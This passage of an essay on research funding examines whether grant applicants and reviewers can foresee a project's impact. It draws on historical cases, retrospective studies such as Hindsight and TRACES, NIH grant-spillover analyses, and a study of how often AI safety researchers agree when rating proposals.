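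No one could have named PCR on an application in 1966, because it wasn't invented until 1983. Brock could have written that enzymes able to work in near-boiling water might suit hot industrial processes. That would have been an honest sketch of a route that identified the useful property but predicted the wrong use. If a reviewer had asked which industry, which enzyme and when, he couldn't have answered.

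PCR worked without the hot-spring enzyme, though clumsily, and Cetus might have searched for a heat-stable enzyme itself once it knew it needed one. But it would have had to know that organisms with such enzymes existed. Because of Brock's work, one such organism was already available, along with a published method for extracting its enzyme. That saved time, though nobody can say how much.

### Steroids before premature birth

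Grant, Green and Mason (2003) describe a more recent medical case in *From Bedside to Bench*. In 1969 Graham Liggins, a New Zealand obstetrician studying what starts labour in sheep, reported that steroid hormones called glucocorticoids could bring it on early. The lambs born this way had well-aerated lungs, while many untreated premature lambs died because their lungs were too immature. Doctors now routinely give steroids to women about to deliver early, which prevents many deaths among their babies.

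Grant and colleagues say that nobody could have predicted this success when Liggins did the work. That is true of the effect on the lungs, but an obstetrician studying the start of labour could honestly have written that the work might help doctors to understand premature birth. The finding did help premature babies, though by protecting them after birth rather than by delaying it. A reviewer who funded Liggins for that reason would have made the right decision, even if they were mistaken about how the work would help.

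Liggins and a colleague published a trial in women in 1972, but many hospitals didn't adopt the treatment until the 1990s. Doctors were persuaded by a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier trials. An economic assessment for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) estimated spending on evaluation between 1976 and 1983 at $7.4 million, and potential savings in treatment costs at $16.5 million to $145.1 million a year. Patients waited about twenty-five years, mainly because testing and adoption were slow, and a better route from trial to hospital might have shortened the delay.

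These researchers could all have named a problem and probably sketched some benefit, but none could have defended the steps that led to the eventual impact. Brock would surely have done badly in a competition scored on impact. The cases are therefore much better evidence against the stronger demands than against asking about impact at all.

### What the stories leave out

These four cases were chosen because they ended well. Grant and colleagues, who then worked for the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity that had funded Liggins, describe the steroid story as an excellent "good news story" for promoting the Trust. This isn't dishonest, but no charity has a similar reason to publicise a sheep study that led to nothing useful.

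Yaqub's collection has the same problem on a larger scale. It began with the papers of Merton, who spent decades gathering clippings about lucky discoveries, including some sent by friends. One correspondent sent an item from an airline magazine and admitted not knowing what was serendipitous about it. Merton wrote himself reminders to check the stories but rarely did. Yaqub built a database of 118 examples from this material, requiring only that each be plausible. That standard is reasonable for finding out what kinds of luck exist, but the database can't show how common each kind is.

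Even a complete list of successes couldn't show whether exploratory work is a good investment, because it leaves out the projects that failed. Suppose 60 of 100 great discoveries came from exploratory projects and 40 from directed ones. If funders had paid for 6,000 exploratory projects and 1,000 directed ones, exploratory projects would have succeeded 1% of the time and directed ones 4%. If they had paid for 1,000 exploratory projects and 4,000 directed ones, the rates would have been 6% and 1%.

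Histories also tend to leave out directed successes, because a team that solves the problem it set out to solve makes a dull story. Sometimes people count such work as luck. Salvarsan, an early drug for syphilis, was the 606th compound that Paul Ehrlich's programme prepared. Each of the previous 605 had gone through its own experiments, yet writers have called the discovery serendipitous.

Other errors leave out evidence that would support the critics. Scientific papers omit dead ends and accidents, and some researchers hide the role of luck for fear of looking less skilled. Yaqub also gives examples of findings that researchers noticed but dropped. Years before others developed insulin, a master's student reported that a secretion from the pancreas controlled sugar in the body. His supervisor dismissed the observation, edited the article before publication, and later apologised. A researcher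 who has promised results to a funder may also drop an odd observation. Discoveries lost this way leave almost no trace, so historians can't count them.

Old grant applications also don't reliably show what researchers expected, because applicants write what they think will win funding. A result can therefore look like a surprise even if the researcher had hoped for it.

### Four attempts to count

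From the 1960s onwards, several groups tried to replace anecdotes with numbers by tracing a set of useful technologies or treatments back to the research behind them. The US Department of Defense began with weapons in *Project Hindsight* (1969), a study by its Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, sponsored *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), carried out by the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. The American physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a study of heart and lung medicine in *Science* in 1976. Grant and colleagues later tried to repeat that study for the intensive care of newborns.

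| | Hindsight | TRACES | Comroe and Dripps | Grant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | NSF | National Heart and Lung Institute | Mainly Britain's National Health Service |
| Sample | 20 weapon systems | 5 innovations | 10 medical advances | 5 medical advances |
| Unit counted | 710 research events | About 340 research events | 529 key articles | Four generations of cited papers |
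| Time window | After 1945 | Back to the 1850s | No fixed start | Typically 13 to 21 years |
| Share called basic | 0.3% | About 70% | 62% | 2% to 21% |

The four groups didn't measure the same thing, so the last row alone doesn't show that anyone made a gross error.

### Weapons and the short window

Hindsight's teams compared each new weapon or piece of equipment with its predecessor and listed the new science and technology in it. They traced each item back to "events", meaning the appearance of a new idea and the work that first tested it. Of these events, 61% aimed to meet a specific weapon requirement. More than 85% of the technological events happened after a group concerned with applications had defined the problem. The study's leaders, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, reported in *Science* in 1967 that 9% of the events were science and the rest technology, and that undirected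 science accounted for 0.3%, or about two events out of 710.

The number strongly favours directed research, but the study's time window explains much of it. Hindsight's final report gives a delay of about nine years between a directed piece of basic research and its use in a weapon, and of twenty years or more for some undirected work. The teams ignored everything before 1945 and gathered their data by 1967. This excluded undirected research from the 1930s, and research from 1950 that needed twenty years hadn't yet reached a weapon. Each team also had only about three months per system, which would favour events that engineers could still remember.

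Scientists objected loudly to the study. A 1967 item in *Physics Today*, *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, reports that even federal officials discounted its direct relevance to the usefulness of basic research in general. Isenson agreed in the final report that the findings didn't diminish the value of very fundamental science. He doubted that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. He also thought a major benefit of undirected research was the training it gave to those who later did the applied work, and a count of events would leave this out.

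Three of Hindsight's less famous findings are more relevant to impact statements. A specific application didn't seem to be enough to predict whether engineers would use a piece of research. It seemed to matter more whether the scientist knew which engineers needed the result, and whether those engineers knew who was working on the problem. If so, a funder might learn more by asking applicants who would want their results than by asking for a long chain of steps to impact.

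The teams also found important scientific contributions from people whose peers had disagreed with their approach. These researchers moved elsewhere and found new funding. The report recommends keeping several sources of funding for every field. This recommendation agrees with the economic argument for backing several approaches at once, although it comes from the study that critics of directed research disliked most.

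Even engineers with a definite product in mind were poor at foreseeing what research they would need. About 41% of the research events behind the Lance missile happened after its development had begun, although its developers had been assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. A detailed route to impact can therefore be badly wrong in directed work too.

### Innovations and the long window

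TRACES looked at magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation. About 70% of the events behind them were "non-mission" research, done to gain knowledge without regard to an application. These events were most frequent twenty to thirty years before the innovation, the period that Hindsight mostly missed.

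A longer window introduces its own bias, however. The further back a historian goes, the less likely it is that anyone had the final invention in mind. No one studying crystals in the nineteenth century, for example, could have been trying to improve a computer memory. The share of work classed as basic will therefore tend to rise with the length of the window, whatever the merits of basic research today. TRACES shows that the innovations drew on old undirected work, but not how much another million dollars of such work would add, which is what a funder needs to know.

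The sample also favored basic science. In matrix isolation, chemists trap unstable molecules in a frozen gas to study them, and the electron microscope is also mainly a research instrument. Such tools probably owe more to basic science than a torpedo or a naval mine does. Hindsight had the opposite bias, because its teams counted only what made a new weapon better than the old one. They left out the science that both weapons shared, and there may have been a great deal of it.

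Each sponsor got a result that suited it. The Department of Defense learned that its programmes had paid, directly or indirectly, for 95% of the new knowledge in its weapons, and the NSF learned that innovation depended on the kind of research it funded. The sponsors' interests could have shaped the studies without fraud, since people who fund missiles naturally choose missiles to study, and a short window seems sensible to someone who wants to know whether recent spending produced results.

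### What counts as basic

In 1966, President Lyndon Johnson said that a great deal of basic research had been done and that it was time to "zero in on the targets". Comroe and Dripps disagreed in their 1974 article, *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery*. They thought politicians were applying a lesson about weapons to medicine, where it might not hold.

For their main study, Comroe and Dripps asked 40 physicians to list important advances, and another 40 to 50 specialists voted on them. The ten advances chosen included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. With 144 consultants, Comroe and Dripps then listed 137 bodies of knowledge that these advances had required, examined about 4,000 articles and chose 529 as essential. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) describes the result as evidence that helped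 persuade policymakers around the world to fund basic medical research.

The famous 62% depends on an unusual definition of basic research. Comroe and Dripps called research basic if the investigator tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, as well as observing and measuring it. A physician looking for the cause of a patient's high blood pressure would qualify. The figure combines the 37% of entries that were basic with no clinical interest and the 25% that were basic with a clinical interest. Under the more common definition, research with no particular use in view, the basic share is 37%.

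In a separate count, 41% of the key articles weren't clinically oriented at all. The share ranged from about 16% for polio to 56% for new diagnostic methods, so no single answer fits all of medicine. In the other 59%, the researchers had shown at least some interest in a disease, which they could presumably have put on an application form. But 41% is a large share, and the researchers who did that work would have had the most difficulty meeting a demand for a route to impact.

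The physician and editor Richard Smith criticised the study in 1987. According to Grant and colleagues, he complained that Comroe and Dripps hadn't said how they chose the physicians, how many had declined to answer or how they counted the votes. The choice of key articles was also uncertain. Outside reviewers who examined 42 of the chronological tables picked an average of 8.4 key articles per table, while Comroe and Dripps had picked 6.7. Nobody reported how often the two groups picked the same articles.

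### The failed repetition

Grant and colleagues started similarly, by surveying doctors, nurses and others who cared for newborn babies. About 45% of some 1,750 people responded to the final round, and they ranked mechanical ventilation first among the advances in the field. The attempt failed at the next step, which was to list the knowledge that each advance had required.

If the team interpreted "essential" strictly, every advance had the same history, from a laboratory finding through animal trials to human ones, but a loose interpretation made the list of essential articles endless. For example, steroids before premature birth became standard treatment only after statisticians had worked out how to combine trials, so the treatment's history had to include that statistical work. The team could find no rule that would lead another group to the same articles, and concluded that the original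 study was not repeatable, reliable or valid.

They then tried a more mechanical method. They searched for papers from 1995 to 1999 on each of five advances and kept the 5% of references that those papers cited most often. They repeated this twice, which gave four generations of papers. They identified basic papers using a standard classification of journals, with *Nature* at the basic end and the *British Medical Journal* at the clinical end. In the oldest generation, the basic share was 2% for ultrasound and 21% for artificial surfactant, a substance that keeps the lungs of premature babies open. The summary gives these as the lowest and highest values, though the detailed results put steroids at 23%. An earlier study of clinical guidelines, using a similar method, had found 8%.

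These figures don't refute Comroe and Dripps either. More than a third of the papers were in unclassified journals, and Grant and colleagues left them in the total. Without them, the basic share in the oldest generation would be about 3% for ultrasound, 37% for steroids and 39% for surfactant. The journal is also a crude guide to whether a paper is basic, since a clinical trial in *Nature* would count as basic and a study of cell chemistry in a clinical journal wouldn't.

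The result also depends on how far back the study looked. Four generations of papers covered only about seventeen years for most of the advances. For surfactant, the share of papers in basic journals rose from 8% in the newest generation to 14%, 16% and 21% in successively older ones, and steroids showed a similar rise. The share might well have been higher still in a fifth generation. Grant and colleagues warned against reading too much into their results and said they weren't arguing against funding basic research.

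Whether Liggins's sheep study counts as basic research depends on the definition. Comroe and Dripps would have called it basic because Liggins was looking for the mechanism that starts labour. Someone using the TRACES categories could have called it mission-oriented because he was an obstetrician working on a problem in his own field. Grant and colleagues would have classified it by the journal that published it.

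All four studies started from successes, so they have the same weakness as the anecdotes. They can show that useful technologies drew on undirected research, and TRACES and Comroe and Dripps make it hard to believe that such research contributes almost nothing. But they include no failed projects, so they can't give a success rate for either kind of research. Grant and colleagues proposed choosing early research from a particular date and following it forward to whatever it led to. Later studies of NIH grants do something similar on a much larger scale, starting from the awards and including those that produced nothing useful.

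## How often funded research lands outside its stated aim

Americans have argued since the 1940s about how far a government can aim medical research. In a 1945 report on postwar science, Vannevar Bush wrote that medical progress had often come from "remote and unexpected sources" and would continue to do so. Senator Harley Kilgore wanted to direct federal money at particular social and economic goals. In 1997 Harold Varmus, then director of the NIH, used a version of Bush's argument against critics who said the agency's spending didn't match the harm each disease caused. Neither side had many figures, and there was still little evidence on how often lucky findings occur when Yaqub set up the project described in the University of Sussex's *Serendipity in research and innovation*.

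Several groups have since followed NIH grants forward to the papers and patents that came out of them.

### Comparing papers with the grants behind them

In 2008, at the request of Congress, the NIH began to label its grants with standard categories for diseases, conditions and research areas, typically about six per grant. The agency doesn't label the resulting papers, so Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, trained 11 machine-learning algorithms to do it, using 90% of the grant abstracts and their NIH labels. They tested each algorithm on the other 10% and used the most accurate one to label the papers from 90,962 grants that began between 2008 and 2016 and cost $94.1 billion in total.

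Aslan and colleagues compared about 1.25 million pairs, each made up of a grant and one of its papers. They called a category unexpected if the paper had it and the grant didn't. Suppose the NIH labels a grant as diabetes, obesity and nutrition, and a program labels a resulting paper as diabetes, obesity and heart disease. One of the paper's three categories, heart disease, is unexpected, and one third was also the median share in the study. Some NIH categories are nearly duplicates, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so the researchers also merged similar ones into 32 clusters and counted again.

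| Papers from NIH grants | All categories | Similar categories merged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one unexpected category | 70% | 58% |
| The same, allowing for labelling errors | 66% | 55% |
| Average share of categories that were unexpected | 40% | 33% |
| The same, allowing for labelling errors | 35% | 30% |
| Every category unexpected | 13% | 11% |

Without merging, about 30% of papers stayed entirely within the grant's categories, 13% left them entirely, and 57% did some of each. So an NIH grant usually produces a paper partly on the stated subject and partly on something else. Bush's followers can correctly cite the roughly 70% of papers that went at least partly outside the grant's categories, and Kilgore's the 13% that left them entirely.

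To check the program, Aslan and colleagues took 40 disease-focused grants at random, with one paper from each. They shuffled the abstracts and had two experts assign each a code from the International Classification of Diseases. They excluded two pairs because one abstract in each fitted no disease code. Of the other 38, the program had found an unexpected disease category in 19. The experts agreed about 18 of those and also found a change of disease in 4 of the 19 pairs where the program had found none. Their total of 22 changes, compared with the program's 19, suggests that the program doesn't overcount much, though 38 pairs is a small sample.

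The allowance for labelling errors may be too small. Aslan and colleagues removed unexpected categories at random, according to how often the program assigned each one wrongly. But they measured those error rates on grant abstracts, and scientists write papers differently from grant applications. If the program makes more mistakes on papers, the true figures are lower than 66% and 55%.

Shared papers may matter more. Many papers acknowledge several grants, so the 1.25 million pairs contain only about 716,000 different papers, an average of about 1.75 grants per paper. Suppose a diabetes grant and a heart grant both support a paper on heart disease in diabetics. Heart disease counts as unexpected for the diabetes grant, and diabetes for the heart grant, even though the two grants together were meant to produce this paper. Some of the 70% must come from this kind of collaboration, but the published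 figures don't show how much.

### Why commissioned grants strayed slightly more

The NIH sometimes issues a request for applications, in which one or more of its institutes set aside money for a narrowly defined area. These requests often follow a directive from Congress, and the institutes typically review the proposals themselves instead of using the standard committees. Grants awarded through these requests rose from 2% of NIH grants in 1985 to over 25% in 2015. If targeting narrows research, papers from these grants should stay closer to the grant's subject than papers from other NIH grants.

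Aslan and colleagues found the opposite, though the difference was small. They adjusted for the grant's size, number of categories, funding institute, starting year and delay before publication. The table gives the differences in percentage points between each kind of grant and other grants. The last two columns cover only R01 grants, the NIH's main type of grant for a single research project, and their equivalents.

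| Kind of grant | Chance of any unexpected category | Share of categories unexpected | Chance, R01 type only | Share, R01 type only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned | +4.4 | +3.5 | +3.5 | +2.5 |
| Disease-oriented | 0.0 | −3.3 | +1.8 | −0.7 |
| Clinical | +2.6 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −3.5 |

The three figures closest to zero could easily be due to chance. Disease-oriented grants, which made up 82% of the sample, were as likely as others to produce a paper with at least one unexpected category, but those categories made up a smaller share of the paper. Aslan and colleagues take this as support for the view, dating back to Nelson and Arrow, that basic research is more likely to produce unexpected results. This support is weak because the difference is only about three points and nearly vanishes among R01-type grants.

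The result for commissioned grants is easier to understand if we separate the subject of the work ("disease-oriented") from who chose it ("commissioned"). A researcher can propose a narrow study of one disease without being asked, and an institute can commission broad work on topics such as how cells repair their DNA.

Without any adjustments, commissioned grants are ahead by about 12 points on the first measure. A further adjustment for the type of grant (research grant, fellowship, large centre or cooperative project) reduces the 4.4-point gap to 2.8. Big collaborative projects publish on many subjects, and the NIH commissions many of them.

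Another part may come from how scientists respond to a call. Myers found in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) that it takes a lot of money to move a scientist even slightly from one topic to another. An immunologist who sees a call for work on a new virus can propose to study how immune cells respond to that virus, win the grant, and go on publishing mostly about immune cells. Her papers would then look unexpected even though her research had hardly changed. Aslan and colleagues also mention the possibility that NIH staff use some calls to fund unconventional science that ordinary reviewers mark down. Such work might well produce results outside the call's stated aim.

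Their data can't separate these explanations, but they do make it hard to argue that funders prevent researchers from finding other things by naming a problem in advance. The records don't show how much each applicant had to promise, so we can't tell from them whether researchers would explore as freely after defending every step of a route to impact.

### Money for a single disease

Yaqub, Coburn and Moore (2024) examined HIV funding in *Research-targeting, spillovers, and the direction of science*. Coburn and three colleagues compared four diseases in *Cross-disease spillover from research funding* (2024), using 337,573 pairs of grants and papers from the world's largest funders of medical research. In most pairs, the paper related to a different disease from the one the grant was for. In *Why researchers change direction* (2025), Coburn cites both studies, along with work by Aslan and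 colleagues, as evidence that research in one area leads to advances in another more than half the time. A paper can mention a second disease without helping anyone who has it, so "advances" is too strong a word for the two studies that counted papers by subject.

Some spillovers help patients. The O'Neill Institute (2025), a health policy centre at Georgetown University, says HIV research played a critical part in developing PD-1 inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system recognise cancer cells. The institute was defending the NIH's HIV budget at the time, so it had a reason to choose a favourable example. Still, an HIV researcher asked for a route to impact in the 1980s would not have mentioned these cancer drugs.

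Spillover can also be a loss for a funder focused on one disease. A charity that pays for research on a neglected disease and receives papers about other conditions may have done some good, but not for the patients it set out to help. Coburn and her colleagues found that how often spillover happened, and in which direction, differed between "rich" and "poor" diseases. They concluded that more money for neglected diseases is necessary but may not be enough to align research with health needs.

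### Basic grants and company patents

A patent is closer to practical use than a paper, though it is still a modest form of success. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) followed 365,380 grants, nearly all those the NIH awarded from 1980 to 2007. About 8% of the grants led directly to a patent, usually one belonging to a university or hospital, while 31% produced a paper that a company later cited in a patent. About 5% produced a paper cited in a patent on an approved drug. Because the study included grants that led nowhere, these are real success rates, which Hindsight and TRACES could not supply.

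Li and colleagues then asked whether basic grants did worse. Since nobody agrees on what "basic" means, they used four measures:

- **Disease.** Among grants whose abstracts concerned a disease, 35% led to a paper that a company cited in a patent, compared with 30% of the others. The others took longer to contribute to drug patents but ended up with a similar number.
- **Patients.** Grants for research on people and grants for other research had almost identical rates.
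- **Commissioning.** Commissioned grants and investigator-initiated grants had similar rates, though the commissioned ones led to slightly more drug patents.
- **Organism.** Among grants with no disease in view, work on simple organisms was almost as likely to contribute to a patent as work on more complex ones. Scientists often choose a simple organism to study a general biological process, with no treatment in mind.

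On these figures, a funder who rejected basic medical research for lacking a stated use would turn down grants about as likely as any others to be linked to a company's patent. But the evidence only partly supports critics of impact statements. Li and colleagues found little evidence that basic grants were linked to drug patents more often than other grants, although one might expect them to be if the largest benefits came mainly from undirected work.

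Both conclusions need some caution. The comparison counts a grant behind one minor patent the same as a grant behind fifty important ones. It also leaves out indirect links, where a patent cites a paper that builds on an NIH-funded paper, and this probably understates the influence of basic research more than that of applied research. But companies cite papers partly to satisfy patent law, so a citation needn't mean that anyone used the result.

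It is also unclear how many of these "basic" researchers had no use in view. Someone who studies cell division in yeast because she wants to understand cancer is doing basic research with a use in view, as Pasteur did, but Li and colleagues would classify her grant as having no disease focus if the abstract didn't mention a disease. All the grants also came from a health agency, and drug companies read the journals in that field closely. Basic research in a field with no such industry could take much longer to be used.

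### Patents from lucky funding

Even a perfect record of grants and patents cannot show whether the money caused the patents, because reviewers may favour fields in which companies were about to invest anyway. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* by using a quirk in the NIH's rules.

A committee of specialists in one area of science, such as cell signalling, scores each application. An institute responsible for a disease or part of the body, such as cancer, then decides whether to fund it. During the years studied, the institute had to fund applications in order of their rank within their own committees, not their raw scores, until the money ran out. A cancer proposal that faced strong competition in its committee could therefore lose to one with the same score from a committee with weaker applications.

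Azoulay and colleagues give a simplified example. Ten applications, each for $2 million, fall close to the cancer institute's cutoff. Five concern cell signalling and five concern tumour physiology, and the two groups have the same average score and average rank. If grants were awarded by chance, each group would expect two and a half, or $5 million. Under the NIH's rules, cell signalling gets two grants and tumour physiology gets three. Cancer research on cell signalling therefore receives $1 million less than expected, and tumour physiology $1 million more, for reasons unrelated to quality.

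They calculated these windfalls from the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cutoff, for grants from 1980 to 2005, and looked at company patents up to 2012. They also tested whether a field that received a windfall one year tended to receive one the next, as it would if windfalls reflected the field's promise, and found no such tendency.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents. This estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about zero to 5.3. It counts every company patent in the related area, whether or not the patent cites NIH-funded work, so it allows for the possibility that public money merely replaced research that firms would have paid for. Older figures still circulate. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a summary of an early draft, gives 3.1, and the working paper's abstract gives 2.3.

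Many of the extra patents were for other diseases. An additional $10 million led to about 1.4 patents in the disease area that received the money and 2.2 in other areas, so about 60% of the gain fell outside the funded area. (Azoulay and colleagues estimated these figures separately from the total, so they don't add up to 2.7.) A simpler analysis of the same data, without the windfalls, gives 2.7 inside and 2.3 outside, or 46% outside. The safest summary is that about half of the gain fell outside the funded area.

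Half is a lot, considering that each institute covers a much wider field than the narrow categories Aslan and colleagues used. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that much NIH research concerns questions relevant to many diseases. For example, the National Cancer Institute might fund a study of how cells divide in frog embryos, and the results might also help people who study ageing or tissue regrowth.

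Their way of linking patents to diseases adds some error, however, because they assigned each patent to the institute that had funded the most papers the patent cited. A patent on a heart drug that relied mainly on general cell biology could be assigned to the institute for general medical sciences, and heart research that contributed to it would count as a spillover. They also left out commissioned grants, because special committees review those, so the finding applies to projects that researchers proposed themselves.

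### Why projects change course

A database can show that a project ended up outside its stated aim, but learning why requires asking the researchers. Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical scientists from several countries about changes of direction between grant and publication, and found that these changes were common and took many forms.

Nearly all of them mentioned serendipity. Some thought it was especially common in curiosity-driven work, while others said a team could design a project to make it more likely. Several said that failures had led them to something new, which fits Manso's argument that a funder who wants exploration should tolerate early failure. Others said new directions came from collaboration. One called it "where a lot of the magic happens", because people who share data or skills see uses that neither would have seen alone.

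Other changes had nothing to do with discovery. Several researchers said that malaria scientists had moved to COVID work because their institutions needed them to. In a grant database, this would look like a malaria grant with an unexpected result, although the move was a sensible response to an emergency. Public health priorities also drew researchers towards some diseases and away from others. For diseases found mostly in poor countries, a lack of trained staff or laboratory supplies could stop a researcher from following up a promising lead.

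Many of those who had changed direction said their funding gave them some protected space to do so. One compared some funders to trains, which can reach only the destination on their track, and others to jeeps, which can explore the country on the way. The comparison is about what funders allow after the award, not what they ask for on the application form.

The interviews rely on the recollections of 21 people who agreed to talk about changing direction, and people tend to remember the changes that worked. The interviews are good evidence that all these causes exist, but they can't show what share of the 70% each one explains.

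### Spillover without surprise

A spillover is a research result that is useful in an area other than the one funded, and a computer can find possible spillovers by comparing area labels. Serendipity depends on what the researcher was looking for and expected to find, which no grant database records. People often use spillovers as a measure of serendipity.

In an early draft, Sampat defined serendipity as research for one disease proving useful for another, and found that 50% to 60% of papers from NIH grants fell outside the main disease area of the institute that funded them. He acknowledged that some institutes fund basic research with no disease in mind and some cover several diseases, so varied results are to be expected. The legal scholar Mark McKenna, who reviewed the draft for the online journal Jotwell in 2015, doubted that this explained everything, but added that some researchers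 may have applied to a particular institute simply because it had the money.

A biologist who studies how blood vessels grow might apply to the cancer institute, explaining truthfully that tumours need a blood supply, and then publish the papers on blood vessels that she had always planned. The database would record a spillover, even though the research led to nothing she hadn't expected. If many applicants do this, asking for routes to impact will itself create apparent spillovers. The more a funder presses people to describe their work in terms of its mission, the further their papers will seem to stray from the description.

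Comparing labels also misses a great deal of luck. It would generally count discoveries like Goodyear's, which Yaqub calls Mertonian, as on target. Goodyear's accident with the stove would count as a rubber project that produced a result about rubber, and Barry Marshall's forgotten culture plates as a study of stomach inflammation that found bacteria in the stomach.

So the 70% includes expected spillovers and leaves out surprises within the grant's subject, which means it could overestimate or underestimate serendipity. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that investigators may have expected a category counted as "unexpected", and they suggest interviews and surveys to check. One easy way to do this would be to ask researchers, at the time of the award, which other fields their work might affect, and compare their answers with the papers a few years later.

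### What the unexpected results were worth

The case against impact statements depends on unforeseen results being valuable as well as frequent. One indication of their value is whether unexpected categories are more common in highly cited papers. Aslan and colleagues repeated their count for the top 10%, 5% and 1% of papers by citations, and the main figures changed by no more than 1.4%. Off-target work therefore appears to be about as common among influential papers as among ordinary ones. This counts slightly against the view that the best science comes mainly from research that departs from its stated aim, and also against the view that such research wastes money.

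Citations measure other scientists' interest, not benefit to patients. The patent study comes closer, with a rough calculation that $10 million of NIH funding leads to about $23 million in drug sales. But Azoulay and colleagues didn't divide those sales between the funded disease and others, and they warn that a few patents are worth a great deal while most are worth little. The critics' case depends on those few, and we can infer little about where they fall from the finding that half of all extra patents fall outside the funded area.

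A count of spillovers also omits what the funder gave up. If a researcher funded to study diabetes spends a year on an odd finding about the heart, the database includes that work but not the diabetes research she would have done instead.

All the papers and patents in these studies came from projects that reviewers had approved, mostly because of their stated aims. Defenders of impact statements can fairly point out that a stated aim didn't stop researchers from producing results outside it. Critics can reply that the missing discoveries are in the proposals that reviewers rejected and in those that scientists never wrote. McKenna raised the possibility that even researchers who depart from a stated aim end up closer to it than they would have without one. If so, looser rules might produce a wider range of results but, as he also observed, perhaps fewer of the treatments people wanted.

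Grant records from a single funding system can't show how stated aims affect research outcomes, because they contain no group of similar researchers who worked without such aims. Coburn proposes that funders create one by supporting some projects in the usual way and others under flexible terms that encourage researchers to follow the work wherever it leads. Funders would then compare the results.

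## Whether reviewers can predict impact, and what looser funding changes

A funder gains from asking for a route to impact only if reviewers can use the answers to pick better projects. The largest tests of how well reviewers predict a project's results come from the NIH. Its committees score scientific merit, so these tests are only indirect evidence on whether reviewers can predict practical impact.

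### What a good score predicts

In *Science* in 2015, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH awarded from 1980 to 2008. Committees had judged each application on its significance, approach, innovation, investigator and research environment, and given it a percentile score, with 0 as the best. Li and Agha counted the papers each grant produced within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the grant or its papers.

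Grants with scores about ten points worse had 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1% of their year. These figures compare grants from the same committee and year whose applicants had similar track records. Without the adjustment for track record, the gap in citations was about 20%, so roughly three-quarters of the gap remained after the adjustment. Reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, the economist Lars Lefgren calls this good news because it suggests that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

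Li and Agha had data only on funded grants. They thought it unlikely that the NIH systematically rejects high-potential work, because funded grants with better scores tended to produce more high-impact papers. But that conclusion depends on the pattern continuing among rejected applications. About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50, and among these, the ones with worse scores received more citations. NIH staff had chosen to fund these grants despite their scores, so they are weak evidence about ordinary rejected applications, but they do show that a committee can badly underrate a project.

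In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

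Both analyses can be right, because scores can be related to average citations while predicting very little about any one grant. In the full sample, the median grant had 116 citations and the average was 291, with a standard deviation of 574. Suppose a funder can pay for half of a pool of proposals whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 20. On Li and Agha's adjusted estimate, funding the better-scored half would bring about 8% more citations than choosing at random. That gain is worth having on a budget of billions, but the funder would still reject plenty of good projects.

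Under the assumptions of the earlier formula, the right weight for a forecast equals the share of variation in value that the forecasts explain, which these results put at roughly 0.01. The true figure for NIH reviewers is probably higher, because Fang and colleagues left out the poorly scored proposals, which reviewers may judge more accurately, and because citations depend on luck and fashion as well as on the value of the work. Still, these reviewers were specialists judging proposals in their own area, and practical benefit several steps away should be harder to forecast.

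The committees' scores predicted patents about as well as they predicted citations, even though the committees weren't assessing whether the work had a route to a product. A funder that judges merit alone may therefore already favour work that companies will use.

### Whether safety researchers agree with each other

AI safety has no thirty-year record of grants and results to test reviewers against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often safety researchers prefer the same proposals, which is easier than testing whether they predict impact. They needed human judgements to compare with those of AI models, because they wanted to know whether the models could judge safety research. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for empirical projects, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience,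 scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them independently scored each set of three, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they agreed with people outside their own discussion 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only when a researcher reported strong confidence, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores matched that preference 77% of the time, and the best AI model matched it 60%.

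So the 77% applies to the clear cases, but a funder has to decide on every proposal. The judges also had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, and a real panel might do better with more time.

A more serious limit is that TASTE measures agreement with experts, not later results. Nobody carried out the 135 projects, so we don't know whether the preferred ones would have turned out better, and experts who agree could all share the same mistaken view. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests AI models on choices made partway through a task and checks those choices against the recorded outcome. It cites evidence that judgements of research ideas often reverse once someone carries the ideas out.

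The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal. A defender of impact statements could argue that a written route would help reviewers see which step they disagree about, but it wouldn't settle who is right. In the imaginary project on structures in small language models, the disputed step is whether the structures recur, which is what the researcher wants the money to find out.

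### Paying for people instead of projects

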